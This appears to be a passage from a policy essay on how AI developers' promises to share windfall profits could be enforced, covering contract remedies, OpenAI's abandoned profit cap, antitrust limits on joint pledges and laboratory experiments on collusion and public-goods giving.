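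How much trade a developer would lose by breaking its promise depends on the capability gap and the ease of entry. With open-weight models about three months behind, most customers of today's leaders could switch without losing much, but customers of a developer with a lead of several years couldn't. Even customers with good alternatives may stay, since they lose nothing themselves when a developer stops paying a charity.

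Staff may not punish a broken promise either, because many own shares and would gain from the breach. *Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes AI startups as unusually dependent on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies. It argues that a company trying to preserve a social mission has to consider everyone it pays in shares, not only its ordinary stockholders.

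Having fewer firms makes scrutiny easier, because a missed payment by one of three famous developers would be front-page news. But influence over the enforcer weakens a developer's incentive to keep its promise, though the evidence for this is thin. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI opens by noting that the company generates thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for the state. OpenAI also promised in the agreement to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its boards' legal duties. An official who sues such a company puts some of those benefits at risk, but that doesn't mean California was more lenient.

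### Five ways to make a promise

Lawyers can write a benefit-sharing commitment in several forms, listed here roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Device | How the developer could escape | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Announce a new policy | Usually nobody |
| Contract with a charity | Break it and risk damages, or persuade the charity to release it | The charity, in court |
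| Charter provision | Amend the charter | Shareholders, or anyone with a veto |
| Trust with voting rights | Persuade the trustees to agree | The trustees |
| Shares transferred outright | Dilute the shares, or move profits to another company | The new owner, in court |

Only the prospect of losing business and trust holds a developer to a public pledge. A charter provision is less secure than it sounds, because in an ordinary Delaware company the directors and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can together amend it, and they would gain from removing it.

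OpenAI's charter bars the company from changing its stated mission without written approval from its nonprofit, which holds a special class of voting shares. But the California agreement doesn't stop the nonprofit's board from giving up those shares. When OpenAI's *Our structure* set out the new arrangement, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and a second was due to leave the company's board within a year. This overlap makes the veto a weaker protection for the public.

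Voting rights also don't give anyone money. A trust can use them to appoint directors who favor sharing, but someone still has to decide to pay. Transferring shares outright avoids that later decision.

The harder a promise is to undo, the more the developer gives up by making it. A developer that expects to dominate will therefore prefer a pledge to a transfer of shares. How hard a promise is to undo also depends on who receives it, because a charity or trustee can usually agree to change the terms.

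### Would a court enforce the Windfall Clause?

A contract may not be enough to make a developer keep its promise. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge (2022), then a law student, examined English law and concluded that a developer close to a windfall would usually do better to break the contract and risk a lawsuit.

The usual remedy is damages, which compensate the charity only for losses that both sides knew were reasonably likely when they signed. If the developer breaks the contract before earning any windfall, the charity has to persuade a judge that one company was about to earn more than 1 percent of the world's output. A judge who considers that "remote speculation" would award nothing for the lost windfall.

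A court can instead order the developer to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English courts won't do this if the charity gave nothing in return for the promise, or if they think money is an adequate remedy. They also won't force a company to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith.

This protection for innocent buyers gives the developer a way to avoid sharing its gains. Suppose a large shareholder of company A privately believes that one of its business units has an 80 percent chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder pushes A to sell the unit to company B, which never signed the clause, in exchange for shares in B. A then gives those shares to its own shareholders. A's shareholders still own part of the unit's future profits, but the charity's claim is against A, which no longer has them. To undo the sale, the charity would have to prove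 what the unit was worth at the time, that its value was enough to trigger the clause, that A broke the contract deliberately or negligently, and that B bought in bad faith.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that selling the technology would not be in a developer's long-term interest. Bridge answers that companies discount distant profits, so a more patient buyer, such as a government, might offer a price they would accept. Managers and shareholders might also sell too early because they want the money now.

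The objection is strongest for promises broken before the windfall arrives. Bridge sees little difficulty in recovering overdue payments, because by then the profits exist. English courts can also reverse some sales intended to cheat creditors, and they can disregard sham companies. The comparison between keeping and breaking the contract leaves out publicity, staff goodwill and political risk, which could change the answer. Bridge recommended consulting an experienced barrister, and expected other common-law countries to have similar rules.

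Concentration may help the charity in court. A judge is less likely to call a windfall remote if the defendant is a clear leader with enormous profits. A buyer would also struggle to claim it had never heard of a promise made by one of the world's three best-known AI companies.

Bridge suggests several fixes. Experts could set the damages, but the developer would nominate skeptics and would know more about its technology than the experts did. The two sides could agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote, but a court might strike out that term as a penalty. Promising the charity a special class of shares looks better, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

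### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is the closest thing to a real test of these ideas. When it created its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned everything above the caps to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It planned to negotiate a cap with each later investor and expected those caps to be lower. It also warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

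The nonprofit's share was a long way off. Investors and employees had to receive a total "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit got any of the remaining profit, according to a January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman*. The same order gives Microsoft's terms:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Cap on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
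| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

The multiples did fall, as OpenAI had expected. The three caps add up to $92 billion, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported was also the return Microsoft was aiming for in early 2023. But the annual increase would have weakened the 2023 cap over time, raising it to about $372 billion, or 37 times the investment, after ten increases.

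### How investors and officials changed the deal

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it wanted to replace this structure. In 2019 it had expected to need around $10 billion to build AGI, but its competitors were now investing hundreds of billions. It wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity." The nonprofit would no longer run the business but would receive shares in a new public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

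Investors soon made some of OpenAI's funding depend on changing its old structure. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a plan for the Japanese investment company to provide up to $40 billion in two payments. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI changed how it divided its profits by the end of 2025, or in some cases early 2026, and $10 billion if it didn't. Keeping the old terms could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion in funding. OpenAI already had a two-year deadline to restructure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025).

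Microsoft could also block the change. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Microsoft agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with such services.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI's nonprofit because they supervise charities under state law. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. In October, Delaware obtained further commitments, including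 that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. California secured 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission.

These substantial concessions protected control and safety but did not save the profit cap. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, still saw a "poignant loss" for the public because the nonprofit gave up its exclusive control over AGI. Another critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company.

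When the deal closed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned about 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. All of them now held ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

Whether this was a good trade for the Foundation depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The following comparison assumes a total cap of $250 billion and ignores timing and any later dilution:

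| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The actual cap in 2025 was probably higher because OpenAI had taken on more investors, which would also raise the break-even point. Still, the nonprofit exchanged most of an extreme windfall for a decent share of ordinary success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, defended the deal by arguing that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrives. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have been more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

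The Foundation would also get extra shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. This would restore part of its claim on a windfall, although OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant."

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in August 2024 over its shift towards profit. OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to enforce a charity's purpose. The judge disagreed in the January 2026 order and let the case go to trial. Whether donors can sue matters for other promises to the public, because ordinary people usually can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. If donors can't either, the public depends almost entirely on an attorney general to enforce those promises.

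Musk wanted a court to make OpenAI and Microsoft return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove OpenAI's leaders and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise. A long-term commitment may be especially vulnerable to deadlines for suing if a developer weakens it in small steps, years before anyone is due to receive money.

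### Competition or success?

OpenAI renegotiated before any payment was due, and the parties that could block or delay the change got something in return. Microsoft received uncapped shares, and the attorneys general received safeguards. The public had no vote of its own and lost the largest potential payments. OpenAI renegotiated again in 2026, when it and Microsoft capped the revenue they share at a total of $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*.

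Competition for capital clearly played a part. SoftBank's terms made the old structure expensive, and OpenAI executive Jason Kwon argued that raising more money for computing could determine whether the company drove technological change or was "just one of the companies doing so." This fits Altman's explanation that the cap suited a world with one dominant developer.

OpenAI's success made its cap on investors' returns more costly to them. By October 2025, Microsoft's caps allowed it a total return of about $104 billion, including the first annual increase, while its new stake was worth $135 billion. Future increases might have closed that gap, but the cap no longer seemed out of reach. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts pressure to change a promise at about this point, however many rivals a company has.

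OpenAI's leaders had also wanted to change the structure before the current race began. According to the court record, Altman shared a plan with Microsoft to end the nonprofit's formal control in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. In 2017, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote privately that "it would be nice to be making the billions."

The number of rivals, the need for capital and the value of escaping the cap all grew over the same few years, so no one can separate their effects by studying one company's history. A dominant OpenAI might have been able to pay for its own computing, which would have given SoftBank less influence. It might also have reached the cap sooner, giving its existing investors even more to gain from removing it.

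## Does antitrust law stop a few developers from agreeing to share?

An assurance contract spares developers the cost of signing alone, but it is also an agreement among competitors, which antitrust law treats with suspicion.

The groups that can cooperate most easily face the most antitrust suspicion, because the repeated-game condition that helps two or three firms keep a joint promise also helps them fix prices. From 2000 to 2024, US guidelines offered a safe harbor to most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. ICLE, a law and economics research center, wants the government to restore it. Ten firms with 2 percent each would qualify, but if three firms split the market equally, any two would hold 67 percent and exceed the limit.

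*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), which examines fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI developers under EU law, describes a similar European exemption for competitors with a combined market share of up to 10 percent. An agreement above these limits isn't automatically illegal, but its members have to be ready to defend it. Hua and Belfield also warn that research cooperation is riskier between close competitors whose other rivals are weak. The legal risk therefore depends on the capability gap between the leading developers and the rest, as well as on the number of firms.

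### Alone, in parallel, together or by law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty both prohibit agreements that restrict competition. US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that they don't ask whether the agreement did any harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with any benefits to competition. The legal risk of a promise to share profit depends largely on how developers arrive at it:

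| Arrangement | Risk in the United States | Risk in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One developer signs a contract with a charity | Very low, since no rival is involved | Very low, if the charity isn't itself a business |
| Several developers make similar pledges separately | Low, if each really decides alone | Low, if each really decides alone |
| Developers agree with each other to pledge | Uncertain, and high if they also limit prices, output or the pace of research | Probably low, but higher if the pledge discourages output |
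| A law requires every developer to pay | Very low | Very low, if the law leaves no choice |

Antitrust law lets developers copy a rival's pledge if each decides to separately, but that can be hard to show. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a theater chain sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, which named all eight. The US Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each went along knowing that the plan called for joint action. If a charity offered every developer the same assurance contract, a court could similarly find an agreement among the developers, even if they had never spoken to each other.

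An agreement to share profits would violate antitrust law only if it restricted competition, and giving away profit doesn't obviously do that. Other forms of sharing are legally riskier. If developers jointly promised cheap access to their models, they would be agreeing on a price, and US courts have condemned agreements on maximum prices as well as minimum ones. A joint cap on investors' returns could look like an agreement on what to pay for capital.

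A legal requirement avoids most of these problems. US law generally protects competitors that lobby together for legislation, even if they expect to profit from it. In the EU, companies aren't liable for conduct if a law leaves them no choice, but encouragement from an official is no defense. The proposal for equal stakes from all the leading firms would therefore be safer as a statute than as a private agreement.

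### The Windfall Clause under EU law

Hua and Belfield see little antitrust risk in the Windfall Clause itself, because a developer signs it with the distributor and not with its rivals. They are concerned about a side deal in which rivals promise each other that they will all sign. They call this an "agreement to agree", and it could break the law if it led developers to sell less to stay below the profit threshold.

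The design of the clause affects how likely this is. Suppose a developer that earns more than 1,000 has to give away 10 percent of its whole profit. It keeps all of a profit of 1,000 but only about 901 of a profit of 1,001, so it would rather stop at 1,000 unless it could earn more than 1,111. If the 10 percent applies only to profit above 1,000, the developer keeps 90 cents of each extra dollar and has no such reason to hold back. The Windfall Clause uses the second design. Hua and Belfield think a developer might still avoid the threshold, because crossing it could attract regulators or frighten investors. They think a regulator would struggle to prove such avoidance, but they rate the overall risk as low.

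Even a low risk can reduce what developers are willing to pledge. The maximum EU fine is 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and customers can sue as well. A developer can also break the law on the day it makes the side deal, decades before it owes anything under the clause. Let L be the expected cost of these penalties. The participation condition becomes:

τ ≤ 1 − (N + L)/S

In the earlier example, where N was 100 and S was 105, an L of 2 lowers the most a developer can pledge from just under 5 percent to just under 3 percent.

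Hua and Belfield say the best way to reduce the risk is to drop the side deal, but they leave open whether developers would sign without it. In the contest model, a developer that signs alone loses heavily, which suggests they might not.

The safety argument for a pledge makes the legal problem worse. In the race models, a joint pledge improves safety because firms compete less hard, but Hua and Belfield count weaker competition on innovation as a possible harm. If developers said publicly that they were pledging to slow the race, they would give a regulator some of the evidence it would otherwise struggle to find.

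A common fund that holds shares in every developer could also have a reason to oppose competition between them. Suppose it owns a fifth of each of three companies, and one of them could gain 10 by launching a cheaper model that costs the other two a total of 15. The fund would gain 2 and lose 3, so it would prefer that the company didn't launch. Hua and Belfield suggest limiting the fund's powers to distributing money, or giving each developer its own fund.

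### Whose benefits count?

If a joint pledge did restrict competition, its good effects might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public. Courts would probably also reject developers' argument that a restrictive pledge helped the poor.

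EU law is more flexible. Article 101(3) exempts a restrictive agreement that produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply this test to sustainability agreements, and define sustainability to include social aims such as human rights.

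However, the benefits have to reach roughly the same people who bear the cost. Under the guidelines, cleaner fuel can meet this requirement because the drivers who pay more for it also breathe the cleaner air. Clothing made from sustainable cotton probably doesn't, because the buyers mostly don't live where the cotton grows. A fund for people in poor countries looks more like the cotton example, since many recipients would never be customers of the developers that pay for it.

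The guidelines also give industry standards on sustainability a safe harbor. Among other conditions, any company must be able to join, and members must be free to go further than the standard and must not exchange sensitive information unnecessarily. The standard must also either avoid a significant rise in price or loss of quality, or cover no more than 20 percent of the market. The leading developers would presumably have to rely on the price and quality condition. It isn't clear that a profit pledge would count as a standard, because it doesn't change what a company makes or how.

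The economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel (2023) takes a stricter view. In a conference presentation, he recommended that authorities demand full compensation for consumers and ask whether companies could get the same benefits in a less restrictive way. Developers could answer that being the only one to sign would cost them too much, but a government could reply that it can tax all of them.

### Could an agreement reduce sharing?

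Companies that cooperate for a good cause may do less for it. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, modeled firms that first invest in making their products more sustainable and then choose prices or output. In the model, firms invest less if they coordinate their investments, but more if they coordinate prices or output instead.

Suppose a cleaner product would win a firm 12 customers, 9 of them from its only rival, and each customer brings in a profit of 10. A firm deciding alone would pay up to 120 for the improvement. But if both firms make the improvement, each wins 12 customers and loses 9, for a net gain of 3 customers, worth 30. Two firms deciding together would therefore pay no more than 30 each.

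Now suppose the firms agree on higher prices but still compete to have the cleaner product. If each customer brings in 15 and the same number would switch, the improvement is worth 180 to each firm. Customers pay for the improvement through higher prices, but Schinkel and Spiegel found that they can still be better off if the products are close substitutes and the investment is cheap enough.

Whether the result about investment applies to benefit sharing depends on what a pledge brings the developer. If it mainly attracts staff and customers from rivals, developers that negotiate together will settle on a smaller pledge than they would make separately. They will settle on a larger one if pledges mainly improve the public's view of the whole industry, because developers that decide separately will free ride. An agreement that sets a minimum pledge and leaves each developer free to promise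 more should work reasonably well in both cases.

The argument for letting firms coordinate prices applies poorly to agreements to share gains. If developers with a joint profit of 100 pledged to share 10 percent of their profit and then doubled it by fixing prices, the recipients would get 20 instead of 10, but customers would lose at least 100. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, customers at least get a better product for their money.

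### The slowdown lawsuit

Antitrust law on cooperation between AI developers became a practical question in September 2026, in a dispute about safety and the pace of research rather than profit sharing. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman later wrote that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption.

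On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, lowering the value of a subscription. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that the subscribers object to private companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

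The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk. They want triple damages and an injunction. No court had ruled on the claims when these reports appeared in September, so the suit shows what developers can be sued for but not whether they would lose.

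A profit pledge would be easier to defend, because subscribers would still get the best product each company could build. But developers might well negotiate a pledge in the same way, with one chief executive publicly proposing a percentage and the others agreeing. If a court accepted that such an exchange can amount to an agreement, developers would have to be careful about how they invited each other to share.

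### Waiver or guidance?

Developers are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

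Some of this suspicion comes from concentration, since a waiver would let the companies with the most market power talk privately about how fast to compete. Felstead (2025), however, argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on safety cooperation opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and feared that if safety could justify less competition, many other social aims would be used to justify it too. Those aims would presumably include benefit sharing.

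The agencies may provide some guidance anyway. In February they began consulting on new guidelines on collaboration, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked them to include safe harbors for AI safety and security. Miller, a practicing lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

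Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter might suit a joint pledge to share profits better than a slowdown, because developers could submit a complete contract with fixed rates and named recipients. But a favorable letter wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, and the department could change its mind long before any developer earned a windfall.

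## What do laboratory experiments show about small groups and commitments?

Most of the models in earlier sections assume that developers calculate their interests correctly and care mainly about money. Economists test such assumptions by paying volunteers, usually students, to play simplified versions of the games in these models. Most of these experiments vary the number of players, so they test that aspect of concentration much better than they test the capability gap, the size of profits or the ease of entry.

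### Markets with two to five sellers

In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms collude if they hold output down to keep the price up. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had volunteers act as firms in markets of two, three, four or five. Two firms colluded to some extent. Three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium output, where each firm maximizes its own profit given what the others produce. Markets with four or five firms never colluded, and typically produced at least the equilibrium output.

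Larger groups failed even though they had more to gain from colluding. Suppose production is free and the price is 100 minus total output. If firms collude perfectly instead of competing, each one's profit rises by 12.5 percent with two firms and 56 percent with four. But the temptation to cheat grows just as fast, because a firm that breaks the agreement while the others keep to it gains another 12.5 percent with two firms and 56 percent with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* similarly attributes the extra collusion among fewer firms to changed incentives or focal points (obvious choices that everyone expects the others to make), not to the number of firms alone.

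Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the results of earlier experiments and ran two more with 368 participants. They found that collusion without communication fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four, whether or not the firms were equal. Horstmann's thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), contained an earlier version of the work that found three and four firms equally competitive, so the second drop is less certain than the first.

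When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 periods, those with two firms slowly became more collusive, but none with four firms became permanently collusive.

These results fit the repeated-game theory, in which firms need more patience to keep an agreement as their number grows. Larger groups may also cooperate less because cooperating is riskier, since a single defector can spoil the result for everyone who cooperated. To separate the two explanations, Martinez Martinez and Normann designed an experiment that changed the number of players without making cooperation harder to sustain in theory.

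Communication can partly offset the difficulty of colluding in a larger group. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that letting sellers talk raised their profits in markets of every size tested, with the largest gains in medium-sized markets. Davies and Olczak (2008) report that the European Commission, when reviewing mergers, seems to have expected collusion without communication only between two fairly equal firms, and that experimental results were consistent with this view. A shared practice of giving among three leading AI developers might therefore not last if they only watched one another. An open agreement would be more likely to last, but it would also attract antitrust scrutiny.

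### Giving in groups of 4 to 100

Price-fixing experiments measure how well firms cooperate to take money from customers. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund that benefits the whole group.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 public goods experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, every student had 50 tokens to keep or put into a shared fund. A kept token was worth one cent. In most of the experiments, a token put into the fund paid either 0.30 or 0.75 cents to every member of the group, including the student who gave it. A selfish student would therefore give nothing, although the group would earn the most if everyone gave everything.

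Groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10 at the lower return, but group size made no clear difference at the higher return. This contradicts the simple claim that people free ride more in larger groups. Even in the last round, when giving could no longer influence later decisions, about 15 to 20 percent of the students in two groups of 100 gave everything, while nearly 40 percent gave nothing.

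The lower return matches the earlier example, in which each signature brings 0.3 to every firm. Firms in a larger industry therefore have more to lose if cooperation collapses, and the same may be true of students in a larger group. If everyone gives everything, a student's earnings for the round rise from 50 cents to 60 cents in a group of four, but to $15 in a group of 100.

Group size does matter if the group divides a fixed gain. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 and found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew. They found no effect of group size alone. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the earlier distinction that having few developers should encourage giving if they divide a fixed gain, but not if each pledge is worth the same to every developer regardless of how many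 developers there are.

One weakness of the 1994 results is that most of the students earned up to three points on their final course grade instead of cash, and made each decision over several days. A student who missed a deadline counted as giving nothing, which happened in 35 to 45 percent of decisions in the later rounds of the largest groups, so the results probably understate how much students were willing to give. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session gave even more than the groups playing for grades.

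### Agreements that people can refuse

Players cannot make binding commitments in either kind of experiment. Kosfeld and colleagues allowed such commitments to test their own theory, in which only as many players join an agreement as are needed for its members to benefit, and everyone else free rides.

Students played in groups of four for 20 rounds. At the start of each round, every player had 20 points and said whether they were willing to commit all of them to the common fund. Everyone then learned how many had volunteered, and the volunteers voted on whether to go ahead. If all the volunteers voted yes, the commitment became binding on them but not on the others. The procedure is a kind of assurance contract, because it binds volunteers only after they learn how many others have volunteered.

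In one version, each point in the fund gave every player 0.4 points, so an agreement benefited its members only if at least three players joined. In the other, each point gave every player 0.65 points, so two members were enough.

| Return to each player per point | Members predicted by the theory | Rounds with an agreement | Agreements that included all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 43% | 83% |
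| 0.65 | 2 | 61% | 68% |

The theory correctly predicted the smallest agreements that players would normally accept, but most agreements were larger. When three players volunteered in the 0.40 version, they approved the agreement only 23 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when all four volunteered. In the last five rounds, groups in which everyone volunteered approved the agreement 94 percent of the time.

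Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness. With three members at the lower return, each member would end the round with 23.3 points while the free rider got 44. Without an agreement, each player would have 20 points if nobody contributed. Most groups of three preferred 20 points each to an agreement that gave the fourth player 44.

But the three volunteers gave up less than a point each by refusing. In rounds without an agreement, players at the lower return still gave 4.2 points each on average, which would leave each player with about 22.5. The volunteers would also meet the same free rider in the next round, so refusing could work as a threat.

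A developer that hopes to free ride on its rivals' pledge to share benefits may find that they drop the pledge, which gives it a reason to join. But if it still won't join, the public may get nothing, even though the others would have gained by going ahead without it. A failed attempt to reach an agreement can also reduce contributions. At the higher return, players whose attempt had failed gave 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the chance to make an agreement, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

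### Why larger groups fail to agree

Detemple and Kosfeld repeated this experiment with 308 students in groups of 4, 8 and 12. Each player had 10 points, and every point put in the fund became 2.4 points, divided equally among the group. An agreement benefited its members if at least half the group joined. If players cared only about money, group size should have made no difference.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
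|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an agreement | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Attempts in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval rate when everyone volunteered | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Attempts in which at least three-quarters volunteered, but not all | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| Approval rate in those cases | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Once everyone had volunteered, larger groups approved an agreement about as often as smaller ones, but everyone hardly ever volunteered in the larger groups. Much of this is simply because more people had to volunteer. If each player independently volunteered three-quarters of the time, everyone would volunteer in 32 percent of attempts with four players, 10 percent with eight and 3 percent with twelve, which is close to what happened. The same calculation gives 42 percent for three players, a group size that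 Detemple and Kosfeld didn't test.

Nearly complete agreements failed because the vote had to be unanimous, and a larger group of volunteers was more likely to include someone who would object. About a fifth of players always voted against an agreement that left somebody out, whatever the size of the group, although they almost always accepted one that included everyone. At that rate, three volunteers have a 51 percent chance of including no such player (0.8³), but eleven have only a 9 percent chance.

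In larger groups, rejecting a nearly complete agreement also put less pressure on holdouts to join. After volunteers rejected one, a player who had stayed out joined the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four, but 28 percent in the larger groups.

This is the best laboratory evidence that a few developers could commit together more easily than many. It applies to gains that the group divides, because each player's return fell as the group grew. Even groups of four failed in about three rounds out of five, so being small does not guarantee success.

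### Letting members set the terms

Players in these experiments could accept or refuse a commitment but couldn't change its size. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) used groups of ten to test whether different terms would attract more members.

Each extra unit a player gave to the common fund reduced that player's own points by more than the last. Without an agreement, a selfish player would give 5 units. Members of an agreement had to give whatever was best for the members as a group, so each would give 15 units in a group of three and 50 if all ten players joined. The stability conditions used for environmental treaties predict that three players would join. Compared with no agreement, each member would then gain 100 points and each outsider 300. If all ten joined, each would gain 2,025.

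Roughly as predicted, only a few players joined. Dannenberg and colleagues then halved the requirement, which in theory should have doubled the membership to six. Because the requirement rises with membership, each of the six would still have given 15 units, but would have gained 400 points instead of 100. But the lower requirement attracted no additional members.

Another rule worked better. Each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. For example, if three developers proposed to share 5, 8 and 15 percent of their profit, all three would have to share at least 5 percent. No member had to pay more than it proposed, and more players joined.

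The published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The rule increased participation, but voluntary agreements still achieved less than compulsory ones. When all ten players had to take part in setting the minimum, they often came close to the best possible result. Members of a voluntary agreement seem to have been less willing to give because outsiders were benefiting at their expense.

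*Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity with simple and qualified majorities for deciding how much members should give, and found that the voting rule had no significant effect on the group's total welfare.

These results suggest that asking AI developers to pledge a smaller share may not bring in reluctant companies, at least if rivals can still stay out. The Windfall Clause offers every company a fixed schedule, whereas a rule based on the lowest proposal would let each company limit how much it commits, but the resulting pledge could be very small. Compulsory participation worked well in the experiments, which is an argument for a law that requires every leading developer to take part, even if it lets them choose the percentage.

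### When an outsider bears the cost

In all the experiments so far, cooperation benefited the players themselves. A benefit-sharing commitment sends money to people outside the industry, so it also depends on whether competing companies will give up profit for others.

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), the economists Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up a laboratory market where sellers could offer a cheap product that took money from a third person outside the sale, or one that cost more to make but avoided or reduced the harm. Many buyers and sellers in Switzerland kept choosing the less harmful product, and buyers paid more for it. This remained broadly true when the experimenters increased competition among sellers or gave buyers less information.

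On this evidence, having more rivals doesn't necessarily make companies less considerate towards outsiders. Buyers' attitudes seem to matter more. When the same researchers ran the experiment in China, the harmful product was much more common, although people in the two countries showed similar concern for others when they made choices outside a market. In both countries, buyers showed less concern than people making a comparable choice on their own.

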